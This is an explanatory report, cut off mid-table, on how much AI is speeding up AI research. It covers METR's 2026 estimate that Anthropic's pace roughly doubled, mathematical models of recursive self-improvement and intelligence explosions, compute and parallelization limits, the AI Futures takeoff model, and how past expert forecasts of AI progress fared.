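Kwa's simplest model treats research as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and discussing results:

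U = M^β

U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and M is 8, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

Surprisingly, the estimated increase in researchers' total output hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, down to 17% of the day in one of Kwa's cases. To still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding 23 times as fast. They spend the hours they saved on other work, and their total output rises 2.75 times. If code replaces other work well, they would spend 83% of their time coding and would need to code only 4.8 times as fast. Their total output would then rise 2.9 times.

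The assumption about quality is much more doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers added about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). AI also makes it easy to write code of little value, and code that passes its tests may still be poor. One study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' passing solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks.

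Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks these effects could reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.5 times as much real code, which would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive. Kwa prefers a productivity estimate of 2.5 times. Code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times the next quarter and 8 times the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of it.

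Research speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up of research is the speed-up of labor raised to the power 0.55. If computing power for experiments stays the same, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require multiplying their output by 3.5.

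Capability depends on training compute as well as research. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and research normally makes algorithms ten times as efficient each year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, effective compute doubles about 5.5 times a year, with 2.2 doublings from computing power and 3.3 from algorithms. If research becomes 1.8 times as fast, the doublings from algorithms rise to about 6 and the total to about 8. Capability, measured by effective compute, then grows about 1.5 times as fast.

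| | Taking the code at face value | With Rush's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8 times | 2.5 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Speed of research | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Growth of capability | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

The exact numbers depend on rough assumptions. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year instead of tenfold, the 1.5 falls to 1.3. But the effect shrinks with each step down the table, so a large figure for code can accompany a modest change in how fast models improve.

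### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anyone with records of a company's models can check directly whether capability has been growing faster, without relying on this chain of estimates. METR had the chance to do this at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked there from August 12 to October 29 with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data.

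The study relied on records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI adds Anthropic's internal tests and models that the public has never used. For an unreleased model, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

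METR estimates that since October 2025 AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

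A pace multiplier is how many times faster capability advances than it did in an earlier reference period. Based on all the evidence, including some it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic's pace multiplier for well-specified tasks was about 2, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the reference period. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it takes the method of analysis as given. With other reasonable choices of method, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation from the spring, also lists several weaknesses in the index itself: most benchmarks were too easy for the newest model, the selection of benchmarks could raise or lower its score, and few models and tests linked the internal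 data to the public data.

METR's reference period falls almost entirely within a time of fast progress for the industry. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a multiplier of 1.9 would come on top of that increase. Anthropic's own progress may still have been unusually slow during the reference period, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

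When METR included models from all developers, the multiplier fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to what happened inside Anthropic, and the drop to 1.4 is little reason to doubt the 1.9. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

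### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring or a lucky discovery. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a simple reading of that guess is that without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

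This is the least certain of METR's main figures. To measure it properly, METR would need a comparison with the same staff using the same chips but no AI, and no such group exists. METR also thinks that other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. In the spring, Anthropic credited the upward bend in its index to human research.

Anthropic's view changed over the year. In April, the company described AI's contribution as well short of a sustained doubling of its progress. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97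 from one of the indicators in that private version. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The result also surprised people who had studied the question. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. This makes it less likely that METR's result merely reflects what its team expected to find.

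The AI systems were still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that the systems could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a detailed account of which methods worked would help a competitor.

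The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down, so readers can examine the index but not most of METR's case for the share due to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for forecasters, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

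Readers who could see the evidence would still have some doubt. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. Another competent team might have reached 1.5 from the same records.

METR disclosed other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic during earlier talks and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

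Anthropic's incentives are mixed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to seem to be making rapid progress. But Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down during METR's visit, so the finding was awkward for the company.

Results from Anthropic may not apply to other companies, however good the study. Anthropic's staff use coding agents heavily, and a company that used them less might have gained less. Anthropic may also have sped up partly because it was catching up with methods that other companies already had. For a forecast of the best models from any company, the multiplier of 1.4 may be the safer starting point, although other companies' unreleased models could change it. All of these multipliers concern well-specified tasks, the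 kind on which time horizons have grown fastest, so they are weak evidence about work that requires judgment.

### Whether the measurements agree

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used its headline result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If capability grows twice as fast while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. AI may not be responsible for all of that speed-up, so Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labor and computing power matter equally for research, the speed-up of labor is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Working faster also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate for today to about 10 times.

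Cotra notes that this closely matches the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff report. The match is weak support, because people have overestimated such gains before. A twelvefold gain is also hard to reconcile with the count of code, which implies that researchers were at most about three times as productive in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter is a fair comparison because it falls near the middle of the year over which METR measured the doubling.

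AI may have helped a lot with work other than code, which Kwa's calculation leaves out. Kwa estimates that making all other work 1.3 times as fast would raise the 2.8 only to 3.2, so closing the gap would take a much larger speedup. The other possibility is that the pace of Anthropic's progress has less than doubled. Taken at face value, the code implies a pace multiplier of about 1.5, close to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers and well within the range it considers plausible. That seems better supported than a full doubling, although METR saw evidence for the higher figure that outsiders cannot assess.

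On either estimate, AI's contribution has to keep rising for progress to stay at its new pace. Hiring and growth in computing power used to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. But faster research uses up ideas faster, while the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate. For progress to accelerate further, AI's contribution has to rise even faster.

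## Mathematical models of progress when AI does the research

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people were still directing the research. If AI systems take over that work, past trends become a poor guide, because the speed of progress will depend on how good the AI systems already are. Forecasters model this case mathematically. In their models, better AI does more research, which produces better AI, and the outcome depends on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

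### Forecasts based on the brain

Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast left this feedback out. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI and when developers would have that much. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra used reference points from biology, known as biological anchors. One was based on the computing power of a human brain, and another on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Epoch AI explains that Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. The median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

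Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, fell short of the required effective compute by a factor of roughly a trillion. Closing that gap would take about 22 years at the rate Cotra expected, but less than 12 at the actual rate.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra based the estimate mainly on a single paper on image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, a gain of almost 70% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that progress on narrow benchmarks probably overstates progress toward a transformative system. Cotra had said that this part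 of the model received the least attention. The anchors drew much more criticism but mattered less, since removing all except the most plausible one hardly changes the forecast date.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model accounts for AI automating AI research. It divides the research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this automation moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran the model with growth rates that Epoch AI had measured, and the date moved to 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore changed the forecast more than adding automation had.

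Cotra's original date could still be right, because transformative AI is defined by its economic effects, which may come well after AI is capable of producing them.

### The feedback equation

Most newer models use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. For AI, it can be written as:

growth rate of A = c × R^p × A^(−q)

- **A** is the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work a company's models can do with a fixed amount of computing power.
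- **R** is research effort.
- **p** measures how well extra effort pays off. If p is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, which lowers p.
- **q** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If q is 0.5 and effort stays the same, progress slows by 29% each time software quality doubles.
- **c** is a constant that sets the starting pace.

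With a fixed human staff, R doesn't change and progress slows as the easy ideas run out.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort, so R equals A multiplied by some constant k. Putting this into the formula gives:

growth rate of A = c × k^p × A^(p − q)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p − q). Progress speeds up if p is larger than q, because the extra effort more than makes up for the harder ideas, and slows down if p is smaller. The table shows one case of each, with a first doubling that takes six months.

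| | p = 0.6, q = 0.5 | p = 0.5, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling | 93% of the last | 107% of the last |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 11 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| First ten doublings together | 45 months | 84 months |

In the left-hand case, infinitely many doublings would take a total of about seven and a half years, so A would reach infinity by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Some limit that the formula leaves out would prevent it, but the formula could still describe a very large rise before that limit takes effect.

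The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. This doesn't follow, because in the right-hand case AI does all the research and progress still slows. But the difference matters less in the short run, since even in the slowing case the software goes through ten doublings in seven years, which makes it about a thousand times better.

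### Estimating p and q

Past growth reveals something about the ratio of p to q. If A has grown at a steady rate, rising effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It follows that:

p / q = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

If research effort tripled every year and software quality rose ninefold every year, the ratio of software quality's continuous growth rate to effort's would be ln 9 / ln 3 = 2. A ratio above 1 means progress should speed up once AI supplies the effort.

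Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, applied such estimates to full automation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They started from earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, with central ratios between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, p was 1.40 and q was 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

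The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three ratios are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress would slow. The data are also crude, because the original study measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area.

A value of 1.40 for p is also hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's theory assumes that doubling them makes progress less than twice as fast. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa used to estimate the effect of extra code at Anthropic, implies a p of 0.55 when computing power for experiments stays fixed. If q were lower in the same proportion, the tenfold speed-up would take about 40 months instead of 17. If q stayed at 1.01, progress would slow, and each doubling would take 38% longer than the last.

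Chan and colleagues discuss biases in both directions. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to better software may have needed more chips, which would make the ratio too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make it too low.

It is also unclear what A should measure. If developers halve the compute needed to run a model, they can run twice as many copies. If they make it smarter without changing the compute it needs, they have the same number of better researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth. In its model, smarter AI cannot keep progress growing exponentially if the number of AI researchers stays fixed. Ord takes a more open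 view, treating efficiency-only models as something like a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How strong the feedback is now

These calculations assume full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the present, when people and AI share the work, and derives the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. METR, where two of the nine researchers work, published a summary in July.

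Their calculation follows one trip around the loop, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

1. Algorithms become twice as efficient, which raises a model's capability by about 4.5 index points.
2. The more capable model increases the company's research effort by some percentage for each point.
3. The extra effort produces further gains in efficiency. The researchers assume that both effort and efficiency have been tripling every year, which makes the ratio of p to q equal to 1.

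The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles the research effort, or raises it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain per point was probably below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when evidence that AI sped up engineers at all was weak. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast. If that is right, each point corresponded to a speedup of about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, in which case the gain per point was even smaller.

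The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, based on a 2024 estimate. If they improve tenfold, as Anson Ho more recently guessed, the ratio of p to q becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% that staff reports imply. But research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months.

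The gain per point also seems to be rising. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting twelvefold speed-ups. An increase from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the 15% threshold if it took no more than about seven index points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reports may be exaggerated and a company's research effort rises by less than its employees' output. METR (2026) regards the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and concludes that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

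Part of the acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, training still needs half as much as before. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

### Computing power for experiments

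AI researchers learn which ideas work by training models, which takes chips. Josh You estimated that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work, and 10% to the final training runs of released models. A company with a million automated researchers would still have to divide its existing chips among them.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The results conflict between two versions of its economic model. Labor can largely replace computing power in one version, but extra labor achieves little without more computing power in the other, which accounts for useful experiments getting larger as frontier models do.

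More efficient algorithms don't remove the problem in that second version. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also let developers train better models, and testing ideas for those models takes larger experiments.

Scaling laws give some reason to favor the optimistic version, since OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so tests on small models would have understated it. Epoch AI has called for experiments on this because the existing data are weaker than most people in the debate realize.

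### Work that cannot be done in parallel

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models produce about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need as much compute to run as today's models.

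Twenty million researchers are useful only if they can do different things at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second research team adds nothing by inventing the same algorithm as the first, unlike a second factory making the same goods. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In standard models, progress can become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell instead assumes that a field can absorb only so much effort at any time, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this limit.

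The feedback equation can include a simplified version of this by having usable effort grow only as A^m, where m is less than 1. The growth rate then depends on A^(mp − q). With p at 0.6 and q at 0.5, progress still speeds up if m is 0.9, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 93%. If m is 0.8, progress slows down.

Nobody has a good estimate of m. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring when the extra agents stop helping. Copies of one model can share code and notes instantly, which should make them easier to coordinate than people. But they also tend to have the same blind spots, so a million copies may explore fewer ideas than a million people would. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual calculations are a poor guide to its timing.

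### How long each cycle takes

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, so capability cannot reach infinity within it. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially if each cycle brings a larger improvement than the last.

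In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. A frontier training run can take three months or more, long enough for nearly six doublings at that pace. To keep up, developers would need a 50-fold improvement from each new model, or would have to keep improving the same model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention both more efficient training and repeated improvements after pretraining as ways around the delay, but say it is unclear how much either can help.

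Tests can be much slower outside AI research. An AI agent can change a training program and see the result within hours, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in areas such as software and mathematics, where AI can check its own work. Faster progress there might later spread to other fields, for example if AI researchers found methods that let models learn from much less data.

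### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combined many of these factors into a simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the version released that December, which has three stages.

The model's first stage ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it for changes in computing power, hiring and help from AI. It also lets time horizons grow faster than exponentially, on the grounds that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length.

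The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes a company's human researchers obsolete. At the start of this stage, AI still lacks research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, design good experiments and learn from them. Taste matters so much in the model because computing power for experiments is scarce, and taste gets more out of each experiment.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. As in the feedback equation, progress speeds up if research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In some simulations, superintelligence follows within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

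The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. With Eli Lifland's values, the median date for fully automated coding was late 2030. Lifland then moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His adjusted forecast gives a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with only eight inputs. It predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

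The project's earlier model predicted full coding automation three to five years sooner. Most of the difference came from changing how the model calculates AI's effect on research speed before coding is fully automated, rather than from new evidence about AI. A forecast that can move that far when its formulas are revised should have wide error bars.

### The November 2026 revision

METR's report on Anthropic moved the forecast dates earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

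All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
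|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, which assumes that software progress alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
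| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so the agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than it seems. If the company's progress or its staff's reports are unusual, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

Anthropic reported that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Extending this trend is also risky because companies probably automate the easiest work first, so the last quarter of it may take much longer than the first. On the other hand, most of the simple extrapolations ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would make their predicted dates earlier.

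The February date deserves the least weight. Fewer than one in 25 of the simulations with Kokotajlo's values produced such a large speed-up, so the method discards nearly all the model's runs and relies on the unusual ones that remain. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is possible, but METR found that Anthropic's systems could not yet, on their own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. When the group also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later.

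Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the post may contain errors. They tried to explain why their model had failed to predict the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion, so it is still hard to know whether the model needs different inputs or different formulas.

### Which inputs are guesses

Growth in computing power is the best-measured input to these models, although outsiders have little data on the newest frontier models. METR's time-horizon trend is also a measurement, but forecasters still have to decide how long a time horizon AI needs before it can replace a coding staff. If one forecaster chooses three weeks of work and another three months, their dates differ by about nine months at the recent doubling time of 131 days.

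The new forecasts depend most on how much AI has already sped up progress. That estimate relies partly on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the total pace multiplier is 1.4, as it was when METR included models from all developers, the same share implies that progress is only about 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. The case for 2027 would then be much weaker.

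Nobody has measured how quickly research taste improves, at least not in a form that fits the model. The closest public evidence, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is Anthropic's comparison of decisions about what to try next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is clear progress, but choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research program, whose results may take months.

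## Expert surveys, forecasting contests and how past forecasts turned out

Every mathematical model of AI progress needs some inputs that nobody has measured, so its makers estimate them using judgment. Surveys and contests collect such judgments from many people. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues complained that the field had too few resolved forecasts to show how much to trust anyone's judgment. AI systems have since settled several questions that forecasters expected to stay open for decades.

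### How the main exercises work

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The project AI Impacts runs it and invites people who have published at leading AI conferences. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a probability and a year, such as a 10% chance that a task would be feasible within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%. To keep the survey short, they asked each person about only 4 of the 39 tasks, so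 each task got around 250 estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts, and the others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

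Its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years, so the organizers can see how they respond to news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, in which members gave dates for AGI and forecasts of METR's time horizon. They also updated their answers from summer 2025 to a question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

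Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the *More Is Different for AI* essays, ran a narrower contest. In 2021 Steinhardt's group paid professional forecasters at the firm Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. Benchmark scores leave little room for argument about definitions, but they are several steps away from what most people want to know.

### How wording moves the answers

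Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half their respondents to estimate the chance of high-level machine intelligence within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. If people had settled opinions, both halves should have produced about the same curve. Instead, the fixed-years half put the 50% point 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities half put it 17 years away. The headline date of 2047 gives the two halves equal weight because the researchers do not know which wording produces more accurate answers.

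Whether the question asked about "tasks" or "occupations" mattered even more. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked not to.

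Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysing the answers also requires judgment calls, both in fitting curves to them and in combining the curves. If two of five researchers gave a milestone a 90% chance within 20 years and the other three gave it 10%, the average would be 42% and the median 10%, and either would be a legitimate summary.

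One LEAP question asked members to predict how the panel would later describe the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported the answers as if they were the chances of each pace. The two can differ a lot. A member who sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and thinks everyone would recognize it if it happened, should expect that most likely nobody will choose "rapid". The institute corrected the post after readers objected.

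Who replies may also skew the results. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a user called lilly argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. This would distort answers about danger most directly, and its effect on forecast dates is harder to guess. Forecasts also differed by background, with respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia giving a date for high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents.

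Forecast dates have also shifted between surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an earlier poll, put even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts surveys gave median dates of 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The median moved by only one year during the six years that produced GPT-3, then by 13 in the year after ChatGPT, which returned it to roughly the earlier poll's range. The groups and definitions were not identical, but a median that moves like this probably doesn't reflect much detailed knowledge about the 2040s.

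### Scores, time horizons and revenue

Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to assess. MATH is a collection of problems from high-school competitions, and in 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them. Steinhardt's forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model, published just as the first deadline arrived, scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%.

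The surprising results came from language models, while the forecast errors on the two image and video benchmarks were small and went in both directions. The best score for recognizing actions in videos was 75.3%, against a forecast of 73.0%. On a test with images subtly altered to fool the model, the best score was 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%.

The forecasts were too low partly because people tend to think in percentage points. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which each equal step of progress multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the odds, and so does going from 10% to about 18%, or from 50% to 67%. The forecasters expected the odds on MATH to double once within a year, but the odds doubled almost four times. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to missing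 this in early forecasts and says later ones had corrected for it by the end of 2025.

The 2022 tournament had the same result with different people. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
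| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An unlikely event can happen even if the forecaster was right to give it a low probability. But if the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 30,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models than people expected would explain all of them. The forecasts are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

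Experts did better than superforecasters on these AI questions. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 tournament questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Most individuals did worse than a program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still didn't clearly beat the program.

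That is a useful warning against adjusting a trend by intuition, but a forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often assumed a rate halfway between the old one and the new one, which turned out to be too slow. As a LEAP member in August 2025, Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best model reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most other forecasters had expected less progress than Todd.

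| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
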